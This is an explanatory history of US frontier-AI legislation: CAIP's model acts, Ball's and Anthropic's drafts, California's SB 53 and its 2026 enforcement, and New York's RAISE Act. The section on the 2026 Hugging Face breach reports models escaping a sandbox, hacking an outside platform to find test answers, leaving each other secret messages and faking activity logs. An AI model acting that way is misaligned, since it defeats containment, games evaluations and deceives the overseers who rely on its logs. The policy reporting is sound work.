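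Three officials called "AI Judges" would decide each case within 60 days. The agency would pick them at random and assign private technical experts to help them. A developer could appeal a refusal to a permanent board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this gave companies too many chances at approval, since the act's main purpose was to avoid approving a dangerous model by mistake.

The judges would score applications instead of checking them against fixed requirements. For a training permit, they would ask whether the developer had stated the system's maximum intended capabilities, could explain how those capabilities would emerge, and would halt training if its predictions proved wrong. For deployment, they would consider the evidence that the system was reliably under control, the plans to trace it and shut it down, and the risk that it could replicate itself or help someone build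 a weapon.

Officials could also consider the applicant's reputation, so they might refuse a developer that met every written standard. Mowshowitz worried that they would favour insiders or deny a permit to someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk. He also calculated that an open model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment, because its developer would lose control of the copies. The act required officials to weigh the benefits of open models fairly, but he could not see how a high-concern open model would qualify.

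The agency would also keep a register of high-performance AI chips. Anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one without the required form would commit a crime, according to Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, a critical article by Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute.

People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer, as could the government. Developers faced strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, with an exception for honest errors. Liability was also joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model was open or that nobody could have foreseen its behaviour.

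Training a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying on an application or defying an emergency order was a crime that could bring 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit brought only six months to a year. Mowshowitz noticed that a developer planning to ignore the agency would therefore do better never to apply.

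The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer if Congress approved. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI development. The head of the agency would have their own emergency powers for a shorter period.

### The reaction to the draft

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it required government permission before speech. Another commentator, Jeremiah Johnson, dismissed it as incompetent. To check that judgment, Mowshowitz asked someone who had done political work on other issues to read the text. The reader found it professionally drafted and called it "a very good v1", but thought that creating a new agency was a serious mistake when an existing one could do the work.

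Mowshowitz agreed with the act's basic design, including monitoring of large training runs and permits for dangerous models. His main complaint was that the act left too many hard decisions to the agency. The drafters did make a specific choice on liability, but he thought they had probably gone too far.

Critics also found provisions that would weaken outside checks on the agency. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a federal rule, and the agency cannot issue another that is substantially the same. CAIP's draft would have treated a rule as different if one important threshold or consequence changed by 20 percent. If Congress cancelled a rule covering models above 10^25 operations, the agency could reissue it with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10^24. Chilson singled out this section, and Mowshowitz agreed that the 20 percent provision should be removed.

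One clause asked judges to amend any part of the act they found unconstitutional if striking it out would leave the act ineffective. The clause drew more attention than it deserved, since it allowed such changes only as far as the Constitution permitted. Despite this limit, Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, read it as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply.

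In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Chilson attacked the act and SB 1047 as products of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded much AI safety work. He wrote that the head of the new agency could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months without anyone's approval. Green-Lowe replied in a letter to the editor that the agency head, an appointed official, could use these powers for only two months without the president's approval.

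Green-Lowe's other replies were weaker. He said the act explicitly exempted weather forecasting, which Chilson had given as an example of its reach. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters could use the short application form, which is easier but not an exemption. Chilson had also written that open-source projects would need to verify the identity of all their users. Green-Lowe answered that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but he did not address the identity checks.

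### The narrower act of 2025

CAIP released a second version, the Responsible AI Act, on April 29, 2025. Green-Lowe described it as more "Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. Mowshowitz's account of the first act, Chilson's article, Green-Lowe's appeal and the announcement by the Center for AI Policy (2025) show the main differences.

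| | 2024 act | 2025 act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Some duties from 10^24 operations; permits for high-concern systems | General-purpose systems; exempts developers spending less than $1 billion on training |
| Permits | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Deployment |
| Who judges safety | Panels of government officials | Private auditors, with a government office checking their work |
| AI chips | Register of high-performance chips | Reports from wholesalers that sell at least 100 specialised chips in a quarter |
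| Private lawsuits | General right to sue | Only for groups with at least $1 billion in tangible damage |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties |

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP)'s 2024 announcement, *Release*, also listed criminal penalties and whistleblower protection among the main provisions. The 2025 announcement listed neither. CAIP instead proposed whistleblower protection as a separate measure, along with stronger cybersecurity, in *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan*.

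Under the new act, an independent auditor would have to certify a model's safeguards before release. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before it issued a permit. Green-Lowe argued that outside evaluators have little bargaining power as long as developers invite them voluntarily, and that a legal requirement would give them more. Many evaluators test an early version of a model, often in a hurry, and the developer can ignore their findings. The Administration would still need enough expertise to recognize a poor audit, so the draft kept special powers to hire technical staff and pay them more.

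The rules on chips and data centres were also meant to prepare the government for a possible pause in AI development. Green-Lowe said that CAIP was not calling for a pause, but he wanted the government to be able to impose one quickly, and the government had no list of the country's data centres. When he raised a pause or a ban with congressional staff, he got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. Raising mandatory audits led to more meetings and to requests for help with bills.

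The 2025 act would have covered far fewer companies than the first draft, and it dropped the government panels. It still required developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model, the feature that had most alarmed critics of the first draft. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) described the new version as roughly the minimum needed to give humanity "a reasonable shot at survival".

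### No sponsor in Congress

No member of Congress appears to have introduced either act. Chilson noted in 2024 that the first act had no congressional sponsor. Kraus's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, CAIP's last regular newsletter, listed eight bills that the group had endorsed but Congress had not passed. It mentioned the Responsible AI Act separately, as something CAIP had published.

A member of Congress could still have borrowed part of the text. CAIP told congressional offices that they could split up the act and did not have to credit the group. Green-Lowe reported that three senior members' offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their own bills, including some that gave a safety office more power or protected its officials' financial independence. He would not name the offices because he said this would break Washington's norms. None of the bills passed, and Green-Lowe did not say that any of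 the edits came from the model act.

Publicly, the group mostly endorsed other people's bills. It joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in supporting a bill to set up a federal centre for AI safety and reliability research, and the bill passed committee in September 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024).

Two Senate bills had more in common with CAIP's drafts. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024, from Mitt Romney and three other senators, would have put frontier models under federal oversight to reduce the risk of cyberattacks and of biological and other weapons. CAIP endorsed it, though Green-Lowe complained that it ignored the danger of an AI system acting against human interests. In 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed federal tests for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric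 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that these tests would cover loss of control and "scheming behavior". Hawley and Blumenthal had already published a short framework of their own in September 2023, and Romney's group had published one in April 2024, so both groups could have written their bills without CAIP's draft.

CAIP did not last long enough to keep promoting its second model bill. It never had more than ten full-time employees, and most of the original volunteers left soon after it made its first professional hires. For a time, Green-Lowe drafted legislation, managed the staff and wrote the funding applications. By spring 2025 the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, but its usual donors would not renew their support, and Green-Lowe warned that it would close within 30 days without new money. In mid-2025 CAIP announced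 in its newsletter that it was shutting down for lack of funds, with a small chance that new donations might revive it.

Federal control over model releases came a year later, through the executive branch. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, described the emerging system as "de facto licensing". Congress had not passed a law with permits, deadlines or appeals like those CAIP had drafted.

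### Drafts from a policy analyst, a developer and a legislators' network

ALEC was in a better position than CAIP to find sponsors because state legislators help write its model bills. The Center for Technological Responsibility lists a version of ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act dated August 30, 2024, two days after the California Assembly passed SB 1047. The list also includes sixteen state bills but does not link any of them to ALEC's text.

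Dean Ball, an analyst who had opposed SB 1047, wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a bill for Congress that deals mainly with transparency. It is close to a finished statute, with definitions, deadlines and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. It still has a few signs of a working draft, such as two definitions numbered 14 and a repeated sunset clause.

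The bill would have required a company to publish a "model specification" if it had at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and minors might foreseeably use its products, covering how its AI should behave and whose instructions the AI should follow when instructions conflict. Developers of any size would have had to publish one if they made language models intended mainly for children. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would have had to publish a safety and security framework, including the conditions under which it would stop training or deploying a model.

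Ball's definition of catastrophic risk closely matches New York's later one, except that its threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries rather than more than 50. The shared wording suggests a common source, probably one of the state bills of the time.

In return for these duties, the bill would bar states for three years from imposing new obligations on how developers build or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. Catastrophic risk is not on the list, but the disclosure category includes safety assessments, so the bill might block new state laws requiring developers to publish them. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI. No member of Congress appears to have introduced Ball's text.

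Anthropic published a much less complete proposal in July 2025, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. A legislature would have to turn this two-page outline into a bill. The outline is not addressed to any particular legislature, and it proposes thresholds for computation, cost, performance, revenue and research spending without giving the numbers. Covered companies would publish and follow a safety framework, name an executive responsible for it, and release a summary of their tests with each new model. The attorney general could seek penalties for violations, but a company would first have 30 days to correct the problem. The outline does not require companies to report safety incidents, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks by people misusing a model.

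The evidence of reuse is strongest for Anthropic's outline. SB 53 contains most of its main elements, and the committee analysis *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) records that Anthropic supported the bill. But Wiener had already added a duty to publish safety protocols to SB 1047 at Anthropic's request, so California's drafters could have taken the idea from that earlier bill.

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted a stronger law. Its new framework proposed tests modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Two years earlier, CAIP had proposed giving the government power to block releases.

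## From the veto to SB 53 and its first year in force, 2024–2026

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 with two parts of SB 1047 that even some critics had supported: whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. At first it did not require developers to write a safety protocol or report incidents, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. Those duties returned in July, after the experts Newsom had called on when he vetoed SB 1047 published their advice.

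### The working group's advice

Newsom's experts formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on June 17, 2025.

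The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that developers know the most about their own models, so the state should make them disclose their tests and safeguards and give outsiders ways to check what they say. It drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. The group wanted developers to report serious incidents and users to have a voluntary way to report them. It also stressed outside evaluation and suggested protecting workers who report dangerous conduct that breaks a company's own policy but no law.

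Legislators only partly followed the group's advice on which companies to cover. The group thought no single threshold was adequate and wanted a way to change what the threshold measured as well as the number. It also warned against thresholds based on a company's size. A small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, and a revenue test might cover large companies in other industries that were only trying out AI.

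The report did not endorse any bill, but much of its advice resembled the last version of SB 1047, which would have required published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside audits. This time the ideas came from experts Newsom had chosen, which probably made them harder for him to reject.

Wiener announced the new version of SB 53 on July 9, three weeks after the report and shortly after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws. According to Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill created legal duties from promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

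### The sponsors and the other drafters

Encode, the youth organisation formerly called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action had both sponsored SB 1047 and returned to sponsor SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a policy group co-founded by the machine learning specialist Thomas Woodside, replaced SB 1047's third sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nathan Calvin, who had explained and defended SB 1047 for the Action Fund, was now Encode's general counsel.

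The sponsors' arguments are better documented than their drafting, and no public account appears to credit any of the three with a particular clause. In a press release by Encode AI (2025), Economic Security's Teri Olle promoted CalCompute as a public option for cloud computing, in line with the group's interest in the earlier bill. Woodside argued for transparency and later explained to reporters why the theft of a model's weights is dangerous. Encode had also organised five open letters against the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which could have made SB 53 pointless.

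The late changes are even harder to trace. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the newspaper asked who had made individual edits, a spokesperson said the office was "unable to answer these questions".

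SB 53 therefore had the same kind of sponsors as SB 1047, but its drafters are harder to identify. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) named SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report as influences on the text.

### What changed between July and September

The July 8 version already had most of the final law's structure. It required developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety and security protocol, issue a report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

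On July 16 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made SB 53 stricter. It added yearly outside audits that would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, leaving time for enough auditors to enter the business. Developers would also have to disclose which capability levels they treated as dangerous and whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. Unlike SB 1047, the bill did not require them to have that ability. To spare startups, the committee limited the bill to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

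Legislators cut back SB 53 in two rounds at the end of the session. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private whether bills with a cost to the state may proceed, released a weaker version on August 29. Dozens more edits followed on September 5. According to the September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

| Subject | Summer 2025 drafts | Final text |
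|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue line | $100 million | $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Models covered | Any foundation model from a covered developer | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Updates to definitions | Attorney General could issue regulations | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
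| Severe harm | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Deception by a model | Reportable unless a test was designed to provoke it | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
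| Local rules on frontier models | No restriction | Preempted |

Dropping the audits removed the only routine check by someone other than the developer. The state would have to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports and outsiders who read the published documents closely.

The change to internal-use assessments also mattered, because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. In July the bill would have required developers to publish assessments of the risk from this use. The final text lets them send summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must keep them confidential. Legislators also weakened the disclosure rules on outside testing. The July 8 text required developers to publish how much access they had given testers and what limits they had put on the testers' work, while the final text only requires them to summarise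 how far outside evaluators were involved.

Preemption of local rules stops a city such as San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, from passing its own frontier AI ordinance. The analysis does not identify who asked for preemption, but the measure spares companies from following different rules within California.

The Attorney General also lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Department of Technology can only make recommendations, so the legislature has to pass another bill to update the thresholds. That process is slow, although the working group had asked for a mechanism that could keep up with the technology.

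A few edits made the bill stricter. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50. At a committee hearing, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener where the number 100 came from and told him it seemed like a lot. "We had to pick a number," Mebust later told the Public Press. The final text also explicitly requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, whereas the July 8 version required it to write, implement and publish one. The duty to comply was central to a dispute over OpenAI's compliance in 2026.

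The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate approved the changes 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### What the law requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework but sets no minimum standard for the safeguards in it. New York's law later took the same approach.

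Every frontier developer must publish a short report with a new model. The report must give the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. The developer can include this information and any required risk summaries in a system card, the technical document that companies often publish at release.

| Deadline | Duty |
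|---|---|
| When releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model | Publish a transparency report |
| Within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Large developers publish the new version and justify the change |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | Report it to Cal OES |
| Within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell the police or another suitable authority |
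| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Large developers send Cal OES a summary of any internal-use risk assessment |
| Every year | Large developers review their framework |
| From January 1, 2027, every year | Cal OES and the Attorney General report anonymised information to the legislature and governor; the Department of Technology recommends changes to definitions |

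Only large developers face civil penalties under the act. Each failure to publish a document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. Cal OES can designate a federal law as equivalent if it is at least as strict, so that companies do not have to report the same thing twice.

Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* calls the duty to report a model's dangerous deception the first of its kind in the world. For example, a developer might test the controls that stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon and find that the model deceived it about how well they work. The developer must tell Cal OES if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

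SB 53 also kept CalCompute, though still as a plan. A 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public interest advocates and technical experts must design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, but the consortium exists only if the legislature funds it.

The law covers few companies. The Public Press counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at about five to eight, but says no existing model met the computation threshold. Epoch AI's estimates contradict this, since they put three models above the threshold, all released before Newsom signed the law.

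### Support and opposition

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before its final passage. It told legislators that it would have preferred a federal law but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It mainly argued that, without a law, competition might lead developers of increasingly powerful models to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Anthropic already published a safety policy and system cards, and other leading developers had adopted similar practices. A company that already does most of what a bill requires also gives up little by supporting it.

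The bill had support from major labour unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups. The September analysis lists nine opponents, four of which would have dropped their opposition if the bill were amended. The Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations against SB 1047. Some groups may not have updated their positions after the September edits, but that does not explain such a large difference.

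The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue. They quoted the working group's warning about company-size thresholds, so this was their best-supported objection. But taken literally, it would have extended the heavier duties to smaller companies. Their other requests would mostly have reduced the burden on large ones. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, more flexible deadlines for reporting incidents and no duty to justify redactions. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified.

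OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. Google took no public position. Meta launched a political action committee to resist AI regulation.

### Was it a workable core or a bad trade?

The favourable view is that Wiener saved the parts of SB 1047 that a state could put into practice. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called SB 53 a "blueprint for evidence-generating transparency measures". The idea is to learn what developers are finding and doing, then use that to write better rules. Woodside defended the bill in the same way, saying "we don’t really know what the harms are going to be". Brookings largely agreed and added that a California law can have national effects because companies rarely keep separate safety practices for different states, but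 it worried that transparency reports might turn into boilerplate.

The Public Press was much more critical, saying that lawmakers had traded away the bill's safety and liability provisions under pressure from industry. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the newspaper that the theft of model weights should be a "huge, huge red flag", yet the final text does not always require developers to report it. The law also lets companies redact trade secrets without giving the state a right to inspect what they removed. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols.

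The newspaper's best-known calculation is less convincing. It divided the $1 million maximum penalty by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life, but the penalty is for breaking the act's rules on disclosure, reporting and compliance, not for causing a disaster. SB 53 created no new liability for harm, so victims would have to rely on ordinary law.

Most of the liability provisions were gone before the 2025 negotiations. SB 53 never contained SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against critical harm or its larger penalties when harm occurred. The 2025 negotiations removed the audits, the wider incident reporting and the public assessments of internal use. These provisions would have produced evidence, so even someone who accepts the case for a transparency law has reason to regret losing them.

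### Disputes over OpenAI's compliance

The first public accusation came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

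In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in a more detailed complaint that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires, in May. In it, the company promised to assess each new model for four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk and apply particular safeguards at higher tiers.

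OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these tiers. It did publish assessments under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra that policy's highest rating for cyberattack ability. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI replied that this framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

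If the description of the two policies is right, the complaint is serious, because the law lets a company choose almost any rules but requires it to follow them. The complaint also shows how public documents can help enforcement, since an outside group could compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards, but only the Attorney General can act on the comparison. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

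Bauer-Kahan said at an Assembly hearing in August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### The Hugging Face breach

The biggest test of the incident rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the software connecting the sandbox to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's answers. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California Assembly background paper for legislators, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13.

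Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain how SB 53 could miss such an event. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers deception of the developer, and Arnold and Llerena thought its hardest condition to meet would be materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

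KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability.

Later evidence strengthened the case for a mandatory report. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks much more like deceiving the developer than the facts known in July did. Whether the incident also showed materially increased catastrophic risk is still debatable.

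The summer 2025 drafts of SB 53 would probably have required a report. Under the July 8 text, a model's deception was reportable even if it did not increase catastrophic risk, and loss of control was reportable if it damaged someone's property or financial interests. The legislature removed both grounds for reporting in the amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents.

Even a mandatory report might have revealed little, because it has to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to ask for more, such as how the developer detected the breach, how long it took to respond and whether there had been earlier warnings.

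The voluntary investigation was also limited. OpenAI let the researchers examine only 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The researchers agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other cases in which their models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those either.

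Wiener now believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI breach. Calvin said the earlier bill would have let the state start work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The audits cut from SB 53 would not have helped, since they would not have started until 2030.

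OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have followed so far. The public does not know how many incidents have been reported, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES need not give the legislature even anonymised information until January 2027.

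### Plans to strengthen the law

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Under the order, agencies must also speed up work on two new laws. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The two laws could supply the auditors that legislators thought were too scarce in 2025, but neither restores the audit requirement dropped from SB 53.

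The most extensive study of how to carry out SB 53 appeared on November 10. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the law as a critical first step but identify three weaknesses:

- California needs more and better organisations that can evaluate models and check developers' claims.
- The state may not receive enough information about serious incidents.
- The law is not ready for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might rapidly produce more powerful systems.

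They also describe decisions officials still have to make, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports need attention first. Their first two criticisms closely match what happened in 2026, when OpenAI set the limits of an outside investigation and its best-known incident fell outside the reporting rules.

Several contributors had a stake in the policy they were assessing. Singer had helped write the working group's report, and Cuéllar had led the group. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, while Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who advised on the study, now works at OpenAI. Another contributor moved to Cal OES. They know the law unusually well because of these connections, but they also have a reason to judge its basic design favorably, so their criticisms are more credible than their praise.

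Eight days later, Newsom's administration proposed going much further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and release. They would also have to report more kinds of incidents and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

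Several of these proposals resemble provisions that Wiener dropped from SB 1047 or that Newsom vetoed, including state safety guidance, mandatory outside checks and a shutdown capability. The cap on recursive self-improvement is new. The recommendations do not change SB 53 by themselves. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any bill based on them.

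## New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025 and rewritten to match SB 53

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a simpler version of SB 1047 and became a modified copy of SB 53. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote it. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and previously worked at startups and at the data analytics company Palantir.

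Bores wrote the first draft in August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and sent it to all the major developers for comment. He wrote a second draft in December and asked for more edits, according to a Tech Brew interview republished by Newsio (2025). In *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published by the AI news site Transformer, Bores said some companies responded in detail. He said venture capital groups in California did not, and that they later became some of the most vocal groups spending money to defeat the bill.

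The role of advocacy groups is much less clear than in California. No public account appears to name an outside group that drafted any of the RAISE Act, and the printed bill lists only legislators as sponsors. Outside groups did campaign for it. Transformer lists labour groups, startups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. Tech Oversight (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, published a letter urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill as passed. The letter was from New York parents, some of whom had lost children to the harms of chatbots and social media. AI safety groups most clearly influenced the drafting indirectly, through the California bill they had co-written.

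### What Bores took from SB 1047

In January 2025, an MIT Technology Review article, reprinted by Government Technology as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, compared an unpublished draft of the RAISE Act with SB 1047. Bores kept the safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections. He dropped the board that would have updated SB 1047's definitions, the public computing cluster and the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. "Parts of the criticism were in good faith," he said of the California debate. By dropping the shutdown requirement, he avoided the argument over open models that had taken place in California.

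The RAISE Act borrowed its design from earlier bills, and two objections to that design still applied. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that a focus on catastrophes overlooks harms such as workplace surveillance and the strain that data centres put on power grids. Hugging Face, which had opposed SB 1047, preferred rules for specific uses of AI over rules for broad categories of models.

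Bores called the result "simplified and streamlined" in an interview for Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* pointed out that when he introduced his bill in March 2025, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and the computing cluster. New York's bill was therefore the fullest successor to SB 1047 for the next four months.

Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on March 27. Like the last version of SB 1047, this version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, used the terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol", and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. It let courts make affiliated companies share liability if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. Fines could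 reach 5 percent of the computing cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, half the rates in SB 1047's March 2024 version.

The bill also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to get similar abilities at a much lower cost. A distilled model could take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train and still be dangerous. The clause targeted companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way.

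### Two rounds of amendments in June

The Senate bill changed twice in the days before it passed. The June 3 version, printed as S 6953-A, still required a yearly audit by an outside body with access to unredacted documents. It replaced the percentage fines with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. The two methods give the same result for a developer that had spent $200 million on computation, but the fixed amounts were harsher for developers that had spent less and more lenient for those that had spent more, including the companies most likely to build the largest models.

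The next version, dated June 9 on the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, removed the audits, the worker protections, the rule on affiliated companies and a requirement that newcomers write a safety protocol before training their first frontier model. It also limited the distillation clause to models that cost more than $5 million to make. Both houses passed the bill on June 12.

They also made it harder to hold a developer responsible when someone misused its model to cause harm. Until June 9, the developer only had to have made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Afterwards, its activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the misuse had to be a foreseeable result that better design or security could have prevented or reduced. There appears to be no public explanation for these late changes, though they address complaints that developers had made about SB 1047.

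### The bill the legislature passed

The version passed in June, Senate bill S 6953-B, applied to "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. A company with no revenue could qualify. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a startup that is thought to train large models but sells nothing.

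Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to:

- adopt a written safety and security protocol describing reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm;
- publish the protocol with redactions and show state officials a nearly complete version on request;
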